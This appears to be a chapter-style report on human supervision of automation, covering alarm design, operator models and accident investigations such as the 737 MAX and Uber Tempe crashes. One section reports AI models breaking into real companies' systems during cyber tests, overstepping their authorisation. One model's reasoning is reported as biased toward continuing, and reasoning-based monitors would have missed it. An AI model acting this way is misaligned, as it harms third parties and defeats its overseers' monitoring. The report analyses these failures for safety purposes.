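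Participants responded faster to a secondary task under management by exception, which suggests they had more attention to spare. However, they rated their workload higher, and their heart rate variability also suggested a higher workload. Several effects were medium-sized, around half a standard deviation. Schreck and colleagues suggest that the two arrangements may lead operators to work in different ways. Operators who have to catch a wrong step before it happens may have less to do by hand but must keep watching. A company that measured workload in only one way could have found support for either design, depending on the measure it chose.

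Workload during normal running is also a poor guide to what happens when the automation fails. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 16 experiments that included occasional failures. They ranked the systems by degree of automation, which is higher when the machine does more of the work, or when it recommends and carries out actions instead of only presenting information. More automation generally improved routine performance, but it made performance worse when the automation failed and the person had to take over. People's awareness of the situation also declined, which probably explains much of the effect. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. It supports Bainbridge's ironies of automation experimentally, although results varied a good deal between studies.

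Models reproduce the trade-off mainly through attention. One model simulates an astronaut supervising a robotic arm and estimates how often the astronaut looks at each display. The estimate depends on how noticeable a change would be, how much effort it takes to look, how often the astronaut expects something to happen there and how much it matters. With more automation, the arm moves more smoothly and the astronaut expects fewer failures. The simulated astronaut therefore looks less often at the display that would reveal a wrong path, and notices the failure later.

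In an experiment with 36 trained participants and three degrees of automation, this model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results. That correlation rests on only three pairs of numbers, and three unrelated pairs would correlate that strongly about 8% of the time. A related model covered an astronaut who also had to look after the cabin atmosphere. Its predicted detection times had a correlation of 0.99 with the measured ones across four conditions, including some in which a decision aid unexpectedly disappeared. But a high correlation shows only that the model gets the pattern right, since the correlation would be perfect even if every prediction were half the true time.

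Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails. Let g be the gain on a routine shift, h the extra loss on a shift when the automation fails, and f the chance of a failure per shift. More automation pays if

(1 − f)g > fh.

If the extra loss is 500 times the routine gain, failures have to occur in fewer than about one in 500 shifts. Making the automation more reliable reduces f, but it may also increase h, because operators get less practice and are less prepared for a failure.

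The adviser in the formaldehyde experiment also helped less in the hardest scenario, but the experiment does not test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself goes wrong, because it varied how difficult the fault was.

### What the operator has already seen

An operator who has watched a level climb for several minutes gains little from a loud alarm when the level reaches its limit. Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025), in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, tested software that makes an alarm less prominent if the operator seems to expect it. The software uses eye tracking to estimate what the operator has already seen, which is part of the operator state *o* in the earlier argument. An open display is poor evidence that the operator has seen what it shows.

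Twenty-four engineering students with little or no industrial experience did two tasks at once. On one screen they kept a tank level between 20% and 60%. On the other they watched seven components in 60-second clips of a simulated plant, and clicked on any reading they expected to set off an alarm within four seconds. Every clip contained one alarm.

Normally the alarm highlighted the reading in yellow and played a chime. The software reduced this to a silent yellow outline if the student's eyes had rested on the reading at least twice between four seconds and one second before the alarm, and if the reading also passed a test. There were three versions of the test:

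- **Proximity:** the reading was in the top or bottom 10% of its permitted range.
- **Entropy:** the reading had varied unpredictably over the past 15 seconds.
- **Prediction:** a curve fitted to the past 15 seconds would cross the alarm limit within three seconds.

In a fourth condition, the software did not alter any alarms. Each student did six trials in each condition. None of the three methods significantly improved control of the tank, though the students preferred them to the ordinary alarm. Herdt and colleagues think the students concentrated so heavily on the tank that the alarms made little difference.

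How often the software was wrong matters more for safety. The three methods covered 432 trials, but the paper's tables give two different figures for the number of alarms the software softened, 65 and 125. The table with the lower figure probably has its labels swapped, because it also lists more correct predictions than the students made in the whole experiment. If so, the students had predicted 36 of the 125 softened alarms (29%) and 29 of the other 307 (9%). Their gaze was informative, but the software still softened many alarms that they had not predicted: 89 of 125 if the labels were swapped, or 29 of 65 if they are correct as printed. Some students may have expected an alarm but been too busy to click, so the true error rate is probably lower.

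Erratic readings caused the most trouble. The software softened 66 of the 144 alarms on them, about twice as many as on either other kind of reading, but the students were not significantly better at predicting these alarms. People may look at something repeatedly because it puzzles them. Herdt and colleagues suggest setting an upper limit on the number of glances and sounding the full alarm again if the operator doesn't respond.

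A safer use of gaze data for the overflowing tank would be to repeat the alarm if nobody has looked at the level since the alarm sounded.

### Three families of models

A monitor may need to estimate how long an operator will take, infer what the operator is doing now, or check whether any sequence of actions could lead to disaster. A different kind of model suits each purpose.

| Family | What it takes in | What it puts out |
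|---|---|---|
| Cognitive architectures | The task, the interface and assumptions about perception, memory and movement | Predicted actions and times |
| Hidden Markov models | A sequence of recorded actions | The probability of each activity at each moment |
| Formal models | Rules for what the operator, machine and process can do, and a safety requirement | A proof, or a sequence that breaks the requirement |

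### How long an operator takes

Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, compare the time an operator needs with the time available. The time needed includes detecting the problem, reacting and waiting for the machine to respond. Because both times vary, they propose estimating how often the time needed exceeds the time available, and accepting a design only if this happens in fewer than 0.1% of cases. The tank would fail this test by a wide margin, because up to 5% of responses would be too late even with the alarm at minute 4.

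A small experiment can't establish that as few as 0.1% of responses are late. Even if none were late, researchers would need about 3,000 independent runs to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. Calculating the total from its parts is therefore attractive.

ACT-R is a cognitive architecture, a general-purpose program that simulates how a person sees, remembers, decides and moves, with a time for each step. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, use similar stages in a simpler equation for digital nuclear control rooms. It predicts how many seconds a person needs to check a value on the display and respond with the mouse:

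T = KᵥN(1 + S) + a + b log₂(D/50 + 1) + K꜀S + αNS

N is the number of visible elements, S is the proportion of pairs of elements with similar names, and D is the distance in pixels that the cursor travels. The first term represents visual search, the terms with a and b represent movement, K꜀S represents the decision, and the last term adds a delay when a display is both crowded and confusing.

Xiao and colleagues fitted the constants to 548 successful trials, 381 by students and 167 by operators, with separate values for each group and for easy, moderate and hard tasks. They held out 30% of the trials for testing. The average error per procedure step was 3.17 seconds, and the correlation between predicted and observed times was 0.66.

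The model's total time seems more trustworthy than its parts. For a hard task with 13 visible elements, an S of 0.2 and a cursor movement of 800 pixels, the published constants give 0.8 seconds for search, 10.5 for movement, almost nothing for the decision and 0.6 for the extra delay, a total of 11.9 seconds. Moving a mouse across a screen takes much less than ten seconds, so the distance term probably includes time spent reading and checking. The constants for search and decision are also at the lowest values that the fitting allowed. Moving two controls closer together would therefore not save ten seconds. Xiao and colleagues say that the term is not meant as pure movement time, but they also interpret its size as a sign that movement dominates for experienced operators.

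The fitting also left out failed trials and extreme times, which matter most for safety. The equation only covers the time after the person turns to the task. In the tank example, the person would spend most of a 14-minute response finishing other work, and the equation would cover only the last few seconds.

### What the operator is doing now

Software that tracks an operator's intentions goes back to the *operator function models* that Christine Mitchell and colleagues developed at Georgia Tech in the 1980s and 1990s. Such a model lists the operator's functions, breaks them into tasks and actions, and specifies the conditions under which each one is needed. The software tries to match each new action to a function needed in the current situation. An action that doesn't match any may be an error, or a workaround that the modellers didn't know about.

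A *hidden Markov model* deals with the same problem using probabilities. The operator's activity is hidden, but it affects the actions that the software can record. Suppose the software checks once a minute whether the operator has used the tank controls, and the probabilities are as follows.

| Recorded in one minute | If dealing with the tank | If working elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| An action on the tank | 50% | 5% |
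| An action elsewhere | 10% | 60% |
| No action | 40% | 35% |

The model also needs the probability that the operator switches activity. For example, an operator dealing with the tank might still be doing so a minute later 80% of the time, and one working elsewhere might turn to the tank within that minute 10% of the time. For each activity, the software first uses these probabilities to update its previous estimate. It then multiplies the result by the probability of the recorded action given that activity, and rescales the two figures to add up to one.

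If the two activities are equally likely at first, an action elsewhere raises the chance that nobody is dealing with the tank to 88%. A minute with no action raises it only to 52%, so inaction provides almost no information. An action on the tank reduces it to 11%, and a second one in the next minute reduces it to 4%. By the earlier calculation, one action on the tank is not quite enough to justify withholding an alert if an overflow is ten times as bad as an unnecessary alert. If it is a thousand times as bad, even two actions are far from enough.

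Software can learn these probabilities from a log without anyone labelling the activities. But the activities it finds are only statistical patterns, and someone has to watch operators to find out what each pattern corresponds to. The standard model also assumes that the chance of an activity ending doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted, which is a poor fit for a two-minute check.

### Proving that a design is safe

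Each simulation run tests one scenario. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, contrast this with formal analysis, which can prove that a property holds in every situation the model allows.

The tank's valve must be shut by minute 20. With the alarm at minute 4 and the delays assumed earlier, a verification program would find that a 3-minute hold by the adviser can make the valve shut too late. Without the hold, the program could prove the design safe, but only for responses of up to 14 minutes.

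Simple addition is enough here. Formal analysis is more useful when the order of events matters. For example, an operator might raise the alarm limit, leave a display open and acknowledge an alarm, and the adviser might then move that alarm down the list. A person could easily overlook the one order of these events in which nobody gets a second alert.

Wang and Pinto consider people much harder to model than machines or their surroundings. Workload, trust and boredom affect behaviour but are hard to define or measure. A designer can avoid part of this difficulty by letting the modelled operator do anything at any time and then finding the fewest restrictions that make the system safe. Those restrictions are assumptions about real operators, and an auditor can check them on the plant.

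### Whether the results hold in a real control room

Students are reasonable participants for a first test of whether people notice one alarm sooner than another. They are less suitable for predicting how control room operators will use an alarm, because they have no habits from previous shifts and don't know the site's equipment. Professionals also differ widely from one another, as the Finnish nuclear crews did in how quickly they noticed the boron release.

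Participants in an experiment also expect something to go wrong. Every fault in the formaldehyde plant began one minute into the scenario, and every clip in the eye-tracking study contained an alarm. Aviation certification tests have a similar problem. Test pilots know which autopilot malfunction is coming and how to respond, unlike pilots on routine flights, who expect none. Under US guidance, test pilots wait before responding, to represent the time an ordinary pilot would take. Sherry and Bashatah trace the assumed three-second reaction time to guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly.

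Researchers can take each participant completely by surprise only once, so in the cabin-atmosphere experiment the decision aid disappeared only at the end. Collecting data on real surprises therefore takes many participants, since each supplies a single measurement.

Sessions are also short. The eye-tracking study lasted about 90 minutes, including breaks. No participant worked a night shift or had a year to learn that most of the alarms were false, so the study can't show whether operators would come to rely on the softer alarms.

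Participants' opinions about what helped them are a poor substitute for measurements. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a trial in which 16 experienced programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer. In a study of 252 doctors using AI note-taking software, 86.5% thought they spent less time on documentation, but their impressions were unrelated to the measured changes. AI tools have improved greatly since the programmers' trial, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but improvements in the tools don't help people judge their own speed. The students' preference for gaze-based alarms is therefore good evidence that these alarms annoyed them less, but weak evidence that the alarms helped them work.

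A model that fits one site may not work at another. Amazu and colleagues tested their error models on runs from the same simulator. Each person contributed three runs, so the same person could appear in both the fitting and the test data. Herdt and colleagues chose their thresholds for one simulated plant. Xiao and colleagues held back trials for testing, but these came from the same interface. A stronger test would use constants fitted at one plant, unchanged, to predict the times at a second plant.

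Until a model passes such a test, a plant can use it to choose between two alarm designs but should set the alarm time from its own measurements of operator response times. The plant could agree with its operators to simulate a tank alarm on a few ordinary shifts each year, without saying when, and time the response until the operator would command the valve to close.

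## Accident and incident reports

Even a surprise test can mislead a designer if it presents a fault without the other alarms and false readings that would come with it. Accident investigators can compare recordings of what operators did in situations too dangerous to stage with what designers expected them to do.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and both crashed shortly after take-off. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations, and its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compared Boeing's assumptions about pilots with what the crews did.

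The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up when the nose was already high. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS could act when either of two sensors gave a high reading for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. On both accident flights the left sensor gave a false high reading, so the software's model of the process was wrong.

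Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. The company assumed that pilots would easily recognise the stabiliser movement and counter it at once with the ordinary controls. If the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes setting two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. US certification guidance allowed such assumptions. Boeing classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This class determined how strict the safety requirements were.

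Pilots also assessed the hazard in a simulator. Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control forces increase and saw the nose drop. But Boeing didn't simulate the sensor fault that could cause this. A false reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides of the cockpit disagree about airspeed and altitude. The simulator test therefore concerned

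P(correct response | the stabiliser moves),

whereas safety depended on

P(correct response | the sensor fails).

The difference is large because the crews were already dealing with the stick shaker when the stabiliser first moved. An earlier Lion Air crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft and landed.

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Lion Air flight | Countered several movements, used the cutout switches, switched the trim back on, saw the problem return and cut it out again | Landed using manual trim |
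| Lion Air 610 | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | Crashed |
| Ethiopian 302 | Countered two movements, the first only partly, then apparently used the cutout switches | Crashed |

All three crews countered the first movement, as Boeing expected, but none immediately treated it as a runaway stabiliser. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt emphasised that the report does not analyse the pilots' decisions. The crews might not have recognised the problem because the first movement stopped after about ten seconds, whereas Boeing expected pilots to identify *continuous* movement as a runaway. The other alerts also pointed to different problems with their own checklists, and the crew that landed went through three checklists. On flight 610, the first officer asked air traffic control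 for the aircraft's altitude and speed, which suggests that the crew did not trust their instruments.

Designers can learn most from the mistake in Boeing's operator model, which was based on a test with only one of the fault's effects. Better instructions after the first crash did not prevent a second. Nine days after the first crash, the US aviation regulator ordered a flight manual revision that described the effects of a false reading and told pilots to leave the electric trim cut out for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already out of trim and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was apparently on again, judging by the recorded data, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

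The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could produce, and that the regulator develop validated ways to test assumptions about pilots. It also wanted aircraft systems to show crews which action to take first. An equivalent test for the overflowing tank would time the operator's response both when the tank alarm sounds alone and when a power failure has stopped the outlet pump and set off thirty other alarms.

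### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied on a human operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers the car, the operator and the company's supervision of its operators.

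The car's model of the process was wrong. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber knew that they did. The company's training course used moving dummies to prepare operators for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely.

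The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency braking, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no alert until the second was over, 0.2 seconds before impact. The tank's AI adviser has a similar flaw when it holds back an alarm that the operator is relying on.

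Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the car drove itself, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log recorded no interaction at the time.

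The NTSB attributes the operator's distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor automation less carefully because it seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Watching television broke the company's rules and did not help the work, so it was not a useful adaptation. But Uber could have predicted that operators would stop paying attention, because the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited in 1983 was already decades old.

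Uber had also weakened its safeguards against this. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then combined the jobs so it could run more cars, arguing that a new tablet had made recording easier. This removed a second observer, who would also have reminded the driver to pay attention.

The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors seldom checked the videos, and usually only after somebody reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation, so the share of checks that found one is unknown. Even so, 18 cases were enough to cast doubt on the assumption that operators were attentive. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos, and she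 had received a performance reward a few months earlier.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false emergency braking, but it was testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45, so this doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at higher speeds.

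### Automated drilling in Norway

Interviews can reveal wrong assumptions before anyone is hurt. *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective* (Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen, 2023) reports interviews with 27 professionals connected with two automated drilling projects in the Norwegian petroleum industry. The interviewees included people from the operating company, suppliers and drilling crews.

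Operators still needed training after robots arrived, because they had to supervise the automation and take over when it reached its limits and switched itself off. Some suppliers had assumed that crews would need no training. Crew rotations sometimes sent untrained people offshore to do the supervising. Operators also left available systems switched off because they did not understand what the systems were doing or how they made their calculations. This is a reasonable precaution for someone who may suddenly have to take over, but the company loses any safety the automation was supposed to add.

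The operators had a weak mental model of the automation, largely because of how the projects had assembled it. Different suppliers provided the drilling cabin screens, the process control and the robots, each with its own logic. New systems brought new alarms, and project budgets did not always cover integrating them into the existing alarm system. Human factors specialists said they often joined projects only in the last 10% of the work, when it was too late to change the basic design.

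In an earlier project, a drilling crew refused to use a pipe-handling robot, and the company sent it back to shore. Its developers had not involved the crew enough to learn what would be useful. That refusal was easy to see, but if a crew quietly leaves a system switched off, the company may still record it as a success.

These accounts are work as disclosed, and two projects are too few to show how common the problems are. But people from several organisations described these problems, including some who had an interest in the projects' success.

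### Counting AI incidents at work

Public databases now collect news reports of AI failures, so researchers can look for patterns across many workplaces. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) attributes 83% of workplace incidents to a mismatch between the AI's traits and what workers wanted. The abstract refers to 1,524 incident reports, but the percentage comes from a much smaller group.

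| Stage of the analysis | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Collected from the AI Incident Database | 1,256 |
| Classified as happening at work | 286 |
| Matched to at least one of 171 job tasks | 214 |
| Classified as caused by a mismatch | 179 |

The figure is 179 out of 214. The analysis leaves out 72 workplace incidents, so the share among all 286 could be from 63% to 88%.

In a survey, 202 workers rated what they wanted from an AI on 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as whether one that drafts a legal case should be practical or imaginative. Each worker rated tasks they knew well. A language model, GPT-5, then read the news reports and assessed each trait. A trait counted as a cause if GPT-5 judged that the AI showed it when the worker needed the opposite and that the incident would not have happened without it, and if the surveyed workers had preferred the opposite.

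One mismatched trait in one task was enough for the whole incident to count. Suppose each of the 12 pairs had a 14% chance of producing a mismatch, independently of the others. The chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.86¹² ≈ 84%.

The traits are not really independent, but with 12 opportunities per task a high total is easy to reach.

The most common mismatch, in 59% of the affected tasks, was a "basic" AI when workers wanted a "precise" one. The instructions to GPT-5 described a basic AI as "fast and simple even if less perfect". Almost any mistake could fit that description, and few people want imprecise work, so the 83% may largely reflect mistakes by the AI. The differences between occupations are more informative. In legal work, the AI was often too imaginative and invented court cases, while in human resources it tended to make fast decisions without explaining them.

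The researchers tested GPT-5's classifications with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In samples of 100 incidents, agreement between GPT-5 and the researchers was 0.85 on whether an incident happened at work, 0.97 on the tasks and 0.90 on the traits.

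These scores are probably too favourable. The first two were 0.66 and 0.76 before the researchers revised the instructions to remove the errors they had found. They tested the new version on the same 100 incidents, but a new sample would have been a fairer test. For tasks and traits, they also judged GPT-5's answers instead of first classifying the incidents themselves, and people can easily accept a plausible answer that they would not have given.

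Agreement between GPT-5 and the researchers also doesn't establish what caused an incident, because both relied on the same news stories. A language model can reasonably sort workplace incidents from others, but concluding that a more precise AI would have prevented an incident requires evidence from an investigation.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also attribute 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers, although their counts (293 out of 378) give 78%. They based this attribution on the preferences of 197 surveyed developers and did not examine the intentions of the people who built each system. The result suggests that developers imagine some work differently from the people who do it, but it cannot show who was responsible for a particular incident.

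### A test that was not isolated

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that versions of its AI model Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet* reports that Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company it worked with, believed the tests were isolated from the internet. Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live. Anthropic at first attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. In September, it published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident.

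The staff's model of the process was wrong, because they thought the test was cut off from the outside world. Their model of the AI was also wrong. Anthropic's checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe, and had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and in which some signs pointed to a simulation and others to reality.

Claude also misjudged its operators in at least one incident. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test network. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often.

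It is less clear what went wrong with Claude Mythos 5, whose written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a post on LessWrong, criticised this approach and called for better thinking about what a model believes when its reasoning is motivated. Anthropic has since withdrawn the claim. It now describes the reasoning as biased towards conclusions that justified continuing, and the behaviour as reckless.

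Good evidence supports the change. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to identify the system as real. When researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Investigators should therefore treat an AI's written reasoning as work as disclosed and compare it with what the AI did.

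The same problem affected automated monitoring. Anthropic later tested its new monitors on the incidents. The monitors that review the AI's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The new monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. A monitor that relies on the AI's description of its surroundings is like an operator who sees the tank level only through the adviser. For these tests, an independent record of outside network connections would have served as the separate gauge.

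### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. An investigator knows which warning sign mattered, but the operator had to pick it out from everything else going on.

In the Tempe case, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It calculated that the operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, even allowing for a curve before the crash site, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. Police also recreated the scene at night, and an officer driving at 5 mph saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. But that officer knew a pedestrian would be there, and was travelling at about a ninth of the test car's speed.

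The NTSB's conclusion still seems right, since the operator was looking down for most of the time available. But the NTSB compared her with an attentive operator, and a designer also needs to know how many operators would still be paying attention after 73 trips on the same route. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and the company's weak supervision as a contributing factor. Another company planning such tests would probably learn more from the finding about supervision, because it can change its own supervision before the first trip.

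Anthropic could return to a point in the record and run the AI again. In one of the four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after realising that it was on the real internet, but in most of the re-runs it continued. By contrast, an investigator cannot put the Lion Air crews back into the same flight to find out how much of each outcome was luck. However, the re-runs take place in a simulation, and the AI may respond differently to a real system.

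### Accidents that did not happen

Investigations start from failures, so they rarely count how often the same behaviour did no harm or prevented an accident. A designer needs to know what proportion of shifts with a particular habit end in an accident, but an accident report gives the proportion of accidents that involved the habit. Suppose a plant has had ten tank overflows, and operators had raised the alarm limit before eight of them. If operators raise the limit on 95% of shifts, the other 5% account for two of the ten overflows. An overflow is then nearly five times as likely on a shift when they leave the limit alone, although the reports make raising it look dangerous. This would not prove that raising the limit is safe, because the two kinds of shift might differ in other ways.

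Successful interventions can appear in the records as failures. Uber listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its self-driving cars. In one, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. This may have prevented a much worse collision, but it counts as a crash. The event would not be on the list if the operator had avoided both vehicles.

The Lion Air crew who landed safely are a rare exception. The NTSB's report includes them because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. According to the report, after landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The report does not mention the captain telling the engineer about the automatic trim, although stopping it was the adaptation the next crew most needed to know about.

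The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic reviewed its old test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident. The search covered about 141,000 runs and found three incidents, but missed a set of runs that included a fourth, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Because such a search includes runs in which nothing went wrong, it can be used to calculate an incident rate. That rate would understate the danger of a live connection if many of the runs never had one.

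For human operators, somebody has to collect the uneventful cases deliberately. On one of the Norwegian drilling projects, a follow-up team visited the rigs after installation to learn how crews used and understood the system. A plant could do the same for the tank by recording what operators do on shifts when it doesn't overflow.
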